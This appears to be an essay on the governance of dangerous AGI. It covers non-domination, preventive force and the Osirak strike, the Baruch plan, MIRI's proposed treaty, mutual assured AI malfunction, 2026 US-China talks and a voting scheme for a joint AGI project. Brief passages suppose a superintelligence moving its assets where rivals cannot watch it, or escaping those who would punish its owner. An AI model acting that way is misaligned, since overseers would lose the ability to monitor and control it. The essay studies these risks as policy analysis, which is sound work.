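The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed an older, republican idea of freedom as non-domination. A slave whose master is kind may go for years without interference. But the master could interfere at any time, so the slave has to watch the master's moods and stay on good terms. In Pettit's view, the slave is unfree because of the master's unchecked power, whatever the master does with it.

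This objection holds even if the most optimistic predictions about a monopoly come true. A ruler who pays everyone $50,000 a year and never arrests a critic still dominates them, because they keep the money and the freedom to criticize only as long as the ruler wishes. Byrnes's hypothetical AI that destroys the world's chips and then deletes itself is less open to the objection than a permanent, benevolent regime, because it leaves no ruler for people to depend on.

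But Pettit thinks that laws can coerce people without dominating them if the people control how the government makes and applies those laws. The many builders in step 2 would also hold unchecked power. A neighbor who could destroy your city on a whim has you at his mercy as surely as a dictator does. So the wish to avoid domination is a reason to prefer whichever arrangement leaves the least power unchecked, which might well be an enforcer that the public can dismiss.

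### Who speaks for humanity

Securitization, in security studies, is when leaders win acceptance for exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to the survival of a thing people value. Traditionally that thing was the state, but the late Nathan Sears wanted it to be humanity. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond by asking who would get to define humanity and choose how to protect it. They fear that the result would legitimate "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", with existing great powers and a global security elite making the decisions. As precedent, they mention the violence already committed in the name of humanity and civilization.

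They call Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world the most dramatic example so far of where uncritical security thinking can lead, in this case to surveillance of the whole planet. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who leaves open whether such surveillance would be good on balance. Their objection also can't show that the danger is imaginary, since a pathogen that could kill billions could do so whether or not the people warning of it have selfish motives.

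Their distinction between threats and risks is more useful here. A threat is direct and looming, as when a particular person is preparing an attack. A risk is a condition that makes future harm possible. Exceptional powers may suit a threat because they can end when the threat does. Hobson and Corry worry that using the same powers against risks makes them permanent and extends them to everything. In the running example, a few of the 10,000 builders are threats and the rest are risks, and an enforcer that can't tell them apart has to treat all of them as threats.

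### The law of striking first

Governments have long argued about when a state may use force against a danger that hasn't yet arrived. The usual starting point is an incident of 1837, when British forces destroyed the American ship *Caroline* near Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". The response also could not exceed that need.

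Many lawyers accept anticipatory self-defense, meaning force against an imminent attack, although others read the UN Charter as allowing self-defense only after an attack begins. Preventive force goes further. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) defines it as military action in anticipation of harm that is neither occurring nor imminent. Using military force to close AGI projects because one of them might someday cause a disaster would fit this definition.

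The best-known test of preventive force came on June 7, 1981, when Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Four people died, one of them a French technician. *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor* (Ruys, 2018) sets out Israel's defense. Israel said that Iraq, which refused to recognize Israel's right to exist, had designed the reactor to make atomic bombs, and that diplomacy had failed. It also said the reactor would soon be running, and that attacking it then would spread deadly fallout over Baghdad. In the nuclear age, it argued, a state didn't have to wait for a first strike that might destroy it.

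The strike fell well short of the traditional requirement that a threat be imminent. Britain told the Security Council that there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity", and Israel itself had acknowledged that Iraq could not have had a bomb before 1985.

Israel's claim of necessity depended on evidence that others disputed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected Iraq's reactors, had found no diversion of nuclear material. France insisted that the reactors were for research. Israel had also cited a statement by Saddam Hussein that turned out to be taken out of context. The United States said that Israel should have exhausted peaceful means first, though one scholar whom Ruys discusses thought Israel had no reasonable hope that they would work.

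Israel's case was strongest on proportionality, because it had attacked on a Sunday to spare the foreign staff, and reportedly before the French had delivered the uranium fuel.

Twelve days after the strike, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole system of IAEA inspections. The resolution stated that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel, which had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. Sweden warned that Israel's reading of self-defense would extend the idea "almost limitlessly to include all conceivable future dangers, subjectively defined".

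The strike may not even have served its purpose. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* argues from new Iraqi sources that it triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. According to a summary of the evidence from Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq had meant the reactor to provide know-how, not plutonium for weapons. Israel could not have known all this in 1981, but an enforcer that had to guess what an AGI project was for would have the same problem.

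### Whether imminence is the right test

The imminence requirement can seem irrational. If force is truly necessary to prevent an attack, then making the victim wait rules out the only defense that would work. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), an article mainly about criminal law, would drop the requirement for this reason. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), the retired military lawyer Thomas Oakley argues that lawyers have misread Webster, who cared about necessity. On Oakley's reading, a state may use force if three conditions hold:

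- an adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack, or something equivalent to one;
- the alternatives have failed or are impracticable;
- competent intelligence shows that force is needed now.

The third condition can include a "last chance" to act before the adversary becomes too strong to stop, even if no attack is near.

The usual reply is that waiting allows time for other remedies, shows whether the adversary really means to attack, and gives it a chance to change its mind. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that waiting can also make things worse. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was much harder to stop. With AGI, waiting may make things much worse, and it may reveal very little because a training run looks much the same whatever its owner intends.

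Some people would avoid the problem by treating the building of AGI as the attack. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that the average person might well see it that way, and that states might strike first in response. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the simplest version of this argument would also condemn industrialization or any other world-changing technology. He thinks building AGI is aggressive mainly to the extent that others have good reasons not to build it themselves. For example, a careful country may hold back because it can't yet trust an AI with its army or police. A reckless rival may then gain an advantage that the careful country couldn't later resist, so the careful country may need to defend itself earlier. Christiano warns that if the argument ignores whether others have good reasons to hold back, it becomes "an almost fully general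 pretense for preemptive war".

Christiano also thinks that longer restrictions need stronger justification. He sees very little social value in getting AI slightly sooner, so modest improvements in governance could justify a six-month delay. He thinks a ten-year delay would be justified only by a danger of catastrophic or irreversible harm. A permanent monopoly would need at least as strong a justification.

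### When the target is a private person

Unlike the Osirak reactor, which belonged to a government, a cheap AGI might belong to a private individual with ten chips. If the builder lives in the enforcer's own country, the law of war has little bearing on the case. Legislatures already ban private possession of nerve gas even when no one is planning an attack, and police can search with a warrant. The legitimacy of such control then depends on whether the lawmakers had the authority to pass the ban and whether the searches and penalties are reasonable.

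The older principles apply again when the builder is abroad. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in a handbook on the use of force, defines anticipatory self-defense to include force against private attackers as well as states, provided the attack is imminent. But the enforcer would be using force on another state's territory, and that state could usually arrest the builder itself. The principle of last resort therefore requires the enforcer to ask that state to make the arrest first. Force becomes easier to defend only if the state refuses or can't act.

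An enforcer would have a better argument from timing than Israel had, because Iraq was at least four years away from a bomb, while an enforcer might have only the two weeks of a training run to act before the AGI could spread. But the enforcer would have equally little time to stop any builder, including the harmless ones. On its own, Oakley's last-chance reasoning could therefore justify searching any home with enough chips at any time. He also requires competent intelligence, however, which the enforcer would lack for most builders.

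Police can unplug ten chips without hurting anyone and return them if they made a mistake, whereas an airstrike on a foreign data center might kill its staff and start a war. A right to prevent private AGIs may therefore include a right to search and confiscate but not a right to bomb.

The aftermath of Osirak is a more serious warning for a world of private builders. After Israel bombed the reactor, Iraq pursued a nuclear program in secret, and ten chips are far easier to hide than a reactor. The site had also been open to inspectors, so the bombing gave other governments less reason to accept inspection. If an enforcer raided builders who had registered with it, builders would soon stop registering.

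### Three enforcers in a world of easy nukes

Suppose that in Bostrom's world, where a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery, strict searches are the only way to save the cities, and they work equally well whoever conducts them. We can then ask whether anyone has the right to conduct them, separately from whether anyone is able to.

In one version, everyone in the world elects the enforcer. This enforcer has the best claim to authority, particularly over the ban, since presumably more than 99 percent of people would strongly oppose private bombs. But that agreement doesn't extend to everything else the enforcer could do with its informants and cameras. A majority vote also doesn't entitle it to execute people on the spot for owning a sheet of glass when it could confiscate the glass. And an electorate can dominate a minority that has nowhere to go. Still, voters can replace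 this enforcer, so it comes closest to satisfying both Pettit and the defenders of democracy.

In another version, a private company invents the only reliable bomb detector and takes it upon itself to stop bomb-makers. If it sees someone assembling a bomb tonight, it may send guards to stop them, as any neighbor might. That does not entitle it to keep searching homes for years. Nobody chose the company, nobody can dismiss it, and its owners profit from the fear it is supposed to relieve. Suppose an elected government offers to take over the detectors after the first month. If the company refuses, it can no longer claim that no better institution exists, so Soares's argument would support its first raid but not its refusal to hand over the detectors.

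In the last version, two great powers agree to police the world together. They can check each other, a safeguard the company version lacks, but they can't be relied on to protect anyone else from an agreement that suits them both. The United States and China, for example, together have a little over a fifth of the world's people. If the two powers kept their own bombs while searching other countries for glass, they would be in the position for which the Council rebuked Israel in 1981. Hobson and Corry's suspicion fits this version best. The two powers could strengthen their claim by submitting to the same searches and giving other countries votes on how the policing is done.

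### Conditions, and whether an emergency excuses them

Buchanan and Keohane think preventive war can be justified, but only within institutions that hold the participants responsible. Under their proposal, a state that wanted to use preventive force would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body judge the war afterwards. If that body found the state's claims false or its force excessive, the state would face sanctions. States that had wrongly opposed the war would also face sanctions, to discourage obstruction. If the Council blocked the plan, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

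*Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018) objects that proposals for preventive war contain little about the conditions the war would leave behind, although whether the war is proportionate depends partly on the chance of a just peace. Plans for a pivotal act, such as burning all GPUs, also contain little about what would follow, so nobody can yet say whether such an act would be proportionate.

Adapted to AGI, the proposal gives four conditions that would make an enforcer's control more defensible. The people subject to the control would have to authorize it, which would answer the objection from consent. The enforcer's purpose would be limited to preventing dangerous AGIs, so that the right to stop them doesn't grow into a general right to rule. The enforcer would be accountable, so people who lost their chips or their freedom for no good reason could challenge the decision and receive compensation.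 Finally, the control would have an end date, so the enforcer would have to justify itself again. Because training would stay cheap, this would probably have to mean that the powers lapse unless the public renews them, as some emergency laws do.

A real emergency can excuse the absence of some of these for a time. Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim without consent when delay would be fatal, but once the patient wakes up, they need consent for any further treatment. By the same reasoning, a government that learned an AGI was about to launch an attack could act without a vote and seek approval within days or weeks.

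The enforcer's authority comes only from the emergency, so it can't rightly use its powers for other purposes, such as using its surveillance to catch tax evaders. The emergency also doesn't excuse the enforcer from answering for its actions afterwards, because keeping records and submitting to a later review wouldn't slow down an urgent raid.

It is harder to settle how long an excuse lasts. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that the danger of nuclear war puts humanity in an emergency condition that the liberal international order has not addressed. If he is right, an emergency can last for decades, and nobody could honestly claim that there was no time to vote. A similar limit applies to Soares, since the absence of a worldwide collaboration is a good excuse for someone who discovers the danger on the day it arrives, but a poor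 one for a company or government that foresaw it for years and spent them trying to win.

A monopolist would also be hard to hold to any of these conditions. Buchanan and Keohane's sanctions need someone able to impose them, and they designed their rules for states that others could still punish. By definition, nobody could punish the holder of a decisive strategic advantage. Even if it sought election, accepted a narrow mandate, promised to step down and kept its promises, people would still depend on its goodwill. For Pettit, this dependence is itself the wrong, so the conditions would have to bind the enforcer before it gained its advantage, or keep it from ever gaining one that large.

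## Prevention without a dominant power: treaties and deterrence

To keep any enforcer from gaining so large an advantage, several powers could jointly prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, with none able to dominate the others. Governments first debated a similar arrangement in the 1940s, when only the United States had the atomic bomb and some people thought it should use its monopoly while it lasted.

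### The atomic precedent

In March 1946, a committee advising the US State Department, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, concluded that inspection alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. Any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

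Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose as his delegate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. Countries friendly to the United States held most of the votes at the UN, so the authority looked to Moscow like an American monopoly with international staff. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

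In the years after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should invite the Soviet Union into a system of world control and threaten war if it refused. He expected Moscow to give in, but he accepted the risk that it wouldn't. He thought the alternative was an arms race ending in a war that would destroy civilization. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, says that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes. That claim goes further than most of what he published, but in a 1959 television interview he agreed that he had supported preventive war and said he did not repent of it.

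The United States never made the threat. It had perhaps ten bombs in 1946, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, so its monopoly did not give it a decisive strategic advantage. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea followed. American officials seriously considered crippling China's program in the early 1960s but held back, and China became another nuclear power that others could deter. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

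Nuclear war nearly happened. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet naval officer, Vasily Arkhipov, reportedly refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false.

Russell's argument had the same form as the one about AGI, that either one power uses its lead to impose control or catastrophe follows. So far neither has happened. Deterrence, treaties, inspections and a growing reluctance to use the bomb have each helped prevent catastrophe, and an argument that allows only two outcomes omits this combination. Russell's remedy might also have started the war he feared, since Stalin could have refused.

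But the long peace is only limited evidence that the danger was small. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be 46 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would still be about 10 percent. The record therefore doesn't rule out that Russell was right about the danger and the world has been lucky. It is evidence against the view that a catastrophe was nearly certain within a few decades.

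Nuclear weapons are also a poor guide to cheap AGI, because making them requires fissile material. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Most of the money went to plants that made uranium and plutonium. Such plants are large, inspectors can measure what goes in and out, and plutonium can't be copied over the internet. Every nuclear power is also a government with cities that an opponent can threaten. Ten thousand AGI builders would face no such bottleneck, and many would have nothing an opponent could threaten.

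The precedent is more useful if AGI needs a billion-dollar cluster, as in the top row of the earlier cost table. Even then, a data center can switch from ordinary work to forbidden training with little visible change.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The modern proposal closest to the Baruch Plan comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The halt has to cover everyone because other developers would otherwise catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would do so in about six months if only the United States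 paused. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²², and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. By the earlier estimates, GPT-4's training used about 20 times the upper limit and Grok 4's about 500 times. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones of that size. The upper limit is about the size of the run based on Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, which would cost roughly $840,000.

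To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because very few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but engineers might later build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

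Limits on compute would not be enough alone. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept falling threefold a year, a training run at the legal limit could match Grok 4 in less than six years. At the 60-fold rate, it would take about 18 months. The draft therefore also bans research that advances frontier AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for safe and narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think governments can enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Officials would interview these researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on a permitted list, since a new method would be a sign of forbidden research.

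States that stayed outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If a state worked toward superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor was such a disruption, and it may have driven Iraq's nuclear program into secrecy.

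Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that new methods of developing AI would make it less effective.

### If one GPU is enough

Cheap training would be a new method of this kind. The 16 H100s that anyone could own without inspection would reach the monitored threshold in about a week at peak speed, and the banned one in about two years. The training run Byrnes expects, on ten H100s for two weeks, comes to at most 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is barely above the monitored threshold, and real runs fall well short of peak speed. A single gaming card would need almost four years to reach that threshold. So if Byrnes is right, someone could train an AGI without breaking any of the treaty's limits on compute.

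The coalition could lower the thresholds a hundredfold, but they would then apply to ordinary gaming computers.

| Part of the treaty | What it depends on | If one gaming GPU is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Dangerous runs being very large | Six months on one card uses about an eighth of the monitored threshold |
| Chip tracking | Few makers and large clusters | Officials would have to track tens of millions of home computers |
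| Research limits | A small, known group of experts | Could delay the discovery, but do little once someone publishes it |
| Export controls | Outsiders lacking chips | Outsiders already have enough |
| Sanctions and disruption | Knowing which state is responsible | Still work against a government that shelters builders |

The research limits matter most because they could work before anyone finds the cheap method, but only if they cover the right research. If the method comes from an obscure specialty, as Byrnes expects, its inventors might be neuroscientists or people working on learning algorithms that have little to do with today's large models. Interviews with the staff of AI companies would not reach these researchers, and banning their work would mean banning parts of brain science because of a prediction about what they might lead to. A ten-year delay would still be valuable to defenders,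 who could use it for slow measures such as better ventilation.

After the discovery, each government would have to police its own builders, and the remaining risk would depend on the governments that did it badly. In the running example of 10,000 builders, suppose defense never works and the treaty's members stop every builder on their territory. If 5 percent of the builders live in countries that don't enforce the ban, the chance of disaster within 30 years is 14 percent. If builders move to those countries until 20 percent of all builders live there, the chance rises to 45 percent.

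A treaty's members can pressure a government that harbors AI builders, but inspectors can count another country's chip factories much more easily than they can judge how thoroughly its police search apartments.

### A monopoly by another name

Some people who want governments to coordinate on AGI accept that the result would be a kind of hegemon, but only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one. The comparison eases worries about tyranny more than worries about effectiveness, because any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. Russia has used its veto to protect itself over the war in Ukraine, and the United States has often used its veto to protect allies. A body with the same rules could not stop an American or Chinese AGI project if that country's government wanted to keep it.

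MIRI's coalition would have a monopoly over outsiders, but no member would have an AGI with which to dominate the others, because the ban would apply to members too. The United States and China would each keep their armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the draft supports their independent efforts to check on each other. A dictator who took over one of the two governments would still face the other.

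People in Nigeria or Brazil might see little difference. The agreement's governing council would begin with only the United States and China. It could admit other states, but Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must consent to changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Their proposal is therefore open to the earlier objection that two great powers can check each other without protecting anyone else.

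The veto creates the same difficulty now as it did for Baruch. If the strongest members keep it, the body can restrain everyone except them. If they give it up, they create an authority above themselves that looks much more like Bostrom's singleton. Cheap training makes this choice less stark in one respect, because the most numerous builders would be private people whom neither the United States nor China wants to protect, and a council with vetoes might readily act against them. The council would still fail if a great power decided to build general AI for itself. A treaty can also lose members, as when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

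### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta chief AI officer Alexandr Wang doubt that a treaty would hold without the threat of force. They argue that armies want the capabilities a pause would forbid, so each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. They also reject an American bid for monopoly, because China could see such a large project from space and, they expect, would act against it.

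They think a standoff already exists and call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In general terms, it works like this:

1. A state races toward an AI that would give it power over all others.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival whether it succeeds or loses control.
3. They respond with espionage and, if necessary, sabotage, and could go as far as attacking data centers.
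4. Because the racing state expects this, it doesn't try.

The argument depends on attack being easier than protection. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data center underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost of a leading project to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else the state values. They want states to agree not to fortify AI projects, and compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their defenses so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first. They would also have states explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, put data centers far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs chatbots.

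Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to attack a state that hasn't attacked anyone. It therefore has the problems of preventive force, including disputed evidence about what a project is for. A missile launch is also fairly easy to recognize, but nobody has agreed on the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. A rival may start a war over harmless research, or wait too long to stop a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves imagine AI research speeding up tenfold. At that pace, if a government took two months to notice a project and decide how to respond, the project would have made 20 months of ordinary progress in the meantime.

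Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, because people would remember the research and could keep copies of the software elsewhere. A superintelligence could move its assets to places its rivals can't watch, ending mutual vulnerability before they found out.

The reply is that a standoff only needs to cause a delay. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect MAIM to last for decades, and they hope the danger of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Their plan is closer to MIRI's than it first appears, because MIRI's treaty also relies on disruption if sanctions fail, and MAIM works better with the transparency that a treaty could supply.

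### When a cheater is deterred

Whether the threat comes from a treaty or from a rival, it has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a cheater gains G if nobody detects the cheating and loses L if somebody does, and that the chance of detection is d. The cheater's expected gain is:

(1 − d)·G − d·L

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when:

d > G / (G + L)

Any detection chance above 10 percent would deter a firm that would gain $100 million from a forbidden training run if undetected and lose $900 million if caught. If the gain and the loss are equal, the chance has to exceed 50 percent. Treaties can therefore work with imperfect inspection if the penalty is large enough.

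The first AGI may be worth much more than a forbidden training run usually is. If a government thinks that winning is worth 100 times what it would lose by being caught, the chance of detection must exceed 99 percent to deter it. Fear of a rival also raises the gain from winning, which then includes not being conquered. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government in this position could accept a chance of 10 percent or more of losing control of its AI. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

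Detection must also come in time. If an AGI has already escaped or defeated the people who would punish its owner, the owner no longer has to fear being found out. If a training run takes two weeks and an inspector visits once a year on a random day, the chance that the visit falls during the run is about 4 percent. Even if an owner who is caught loses the gain from the run, the penalty must be about 25 times that gain to deter it. Monthly visits on random days would raise the chance to almost half, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain would then be enough. But visiting every home with a suitable chip once a month would take a police state.

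After the Irish Republican Army failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it told the British government that "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always". Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma. They also describe an "attacker's dilemma", in which the attacker must avoid detection at every step and the defender needs to notice only one. The writer Richard Bejtlich made this point about computer intruders in 2009 and added that bigger incidents are more likely to be noticed. If each step of a plot carries a 5 percent chance of exposure, the total chance is 14 percent for a plot with three steps and 64 percent for one with 20.

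In the first case, a penalty a little over half the gain is enough to deter a rational plotter, but in the second it has to be six times the gain. Large state projects, with thousands of staff and years of construction, are much closer to the first case, while a builder who buys ten chips, downloads a method and starts a training run is closer to the second. The attacker's dilemma could still help later if the AGI's owner needed many steps to turn it into a weapon.

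### The careless and the suicidal

The condition assumes that the cheater correctly estimates the chance of detection, d, and cares about the penalty, L. Suppose building an AGI is worth 10 to its builder, the penalty is 90, and the true chance of detection is 20 percent, twice what deterrence requires.

| Builder | How the builder differs | Expected gain as the builder sees it | With a penalty ten times larger |
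|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Knows the true odds | −10 | −172 |
| Careless | Thinks the chance of detection is 1 percent | +9 | +0.9 |
| Suicidal | Doesn't mind the penalty | +8 | +8 |

Only the calculating builder holds back. The careless builder goes ahead even when the penalty is ten times larger, because they multiply it by a chance that they have badly underestimated. For the suicidal builder, L is zero, so the condition requires d to exceed 100 percent, which is impossible. Penalties for accidents are also weak because a builder who is sure that an AGI is safe doesn't expect an accident.

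Detection reduces the danger from these people only by catching them. In the running example, suppose that nine-tenths of the risk comes from people who respond to incentives. Perfect deterrence of that group would cut the chance of disaster from 95 to 26 percent. Catching a fifth of the remaining dangerous builders in time would lower it only to 21 percent, and catching half would lower it to 14 percent. If half the risk came from people whom nobody could deter, the chance would be 78 percent with everyone else deterred and before the police caught anyone.

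Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that MAIM requires destabilizing AI to remain in the hands of rational actors, and they add a separate pillar, nonproliferation, to keep it from terrorists and rogue states. They would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses, officials would track each chip and punish smugglers, and chips could report their location or disable themselves if moved to a forbidden country. They would also protect the weights of powerful models from theft and make the models refuse dangerous requests.

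This pillar makes sense for the AI of 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests, and infer that denying someone chips denies them capability. But that correlation comes from models built by broadly similar methods. If a brain-like AGI could learn on one gaming card, people would already have the necessary chips at home, builders could train their own models instead of stealing weights, and a malicious builder could make a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Rational governments would still have reason to deter each other, but this pillar would no longer stop careless or suicidal people from building AGI, and MAIM depends on stopping them.

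### Diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China have started to discuss these dangers, but nothing they have announced limits what anyone may train. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for incidents. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the next exchange on the technology's risks and benefits was due by November.

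On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks to lead the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Direct alerts could help with one weakness of MAIM, because a government that can quickly explain an accident is less likely to have it mistaken for an attack.

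The rivalry continued during the talks. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

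Bessent did announce one new understanding between the two leaders, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The promise appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Nobody has said what d or L in the deterrence condition would be. The promise also concerns how armies use AI, and it would not stop a government or a private person from building a more dangerous AI.

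The leaders' public remarks suggest that they want different things. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that he later said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". If Trump believes that last remark, his G is very large.

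In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the accord could matter while the most dangerous models come from a few large companies. It places no requirements on a builder with ten chips, and it has no legal penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

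There are some signs of the political will that MIRI's treaty lacks. On November 22, Wang, who proposed MAIM with two others, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to gain about six months.

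## Ways to limit a dominant power

If treaties and deterrence can't stop every dangerous builder, governments could accept an enforcer with overwhelming power and try to limit how it uses that power. The limits have to hold against the enforcer, which will be stronger than anyone who objects. They also have to work when training an AGI takes only ten chips, because that is when an enforcer seems most necessary.

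### A joint project with votes and vetoes

Several countries could own the dominant AI together, so that none of them controls it alone. The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It borrows its structure from Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The members would hire one or more companies to build AGI and then superintelligence. They would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and would ban rival frontier training in their own countries.

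Each country's votes would match its share of the project. The United States would have 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that stop training frontier models, and investors could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Forethought says the aim is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and leave the rest to the United States, which makes American agreement more likely.

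| Decision | What it takes | Can the US do it alone? | Can the others do it without the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday matters | More than half the votes | Yes | No |
| Major decisions, such as deploying a model | Two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | No | No |
| Decrypting the AI's weights | Six of the nine founders | No | Yes |

The other countries can block a major decision but can't make one, because they hold at most 48 percent of the votes. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the project couldn't punish the United States for breaking the rules unless the United States voted for the punishment.

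The two-thirds threshold is also weaker than it looks. Until someone buys the 23 percent on offer, the United States holds 52 of the 77 issued shares, or 67.5 percent. If only issued shares count, it passes the threshold by itself, and the only remaining check is the rule that six founders must agree, which the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits. Forethought expects many of the proposal's details to be wrong, and this one would be easy to fix.

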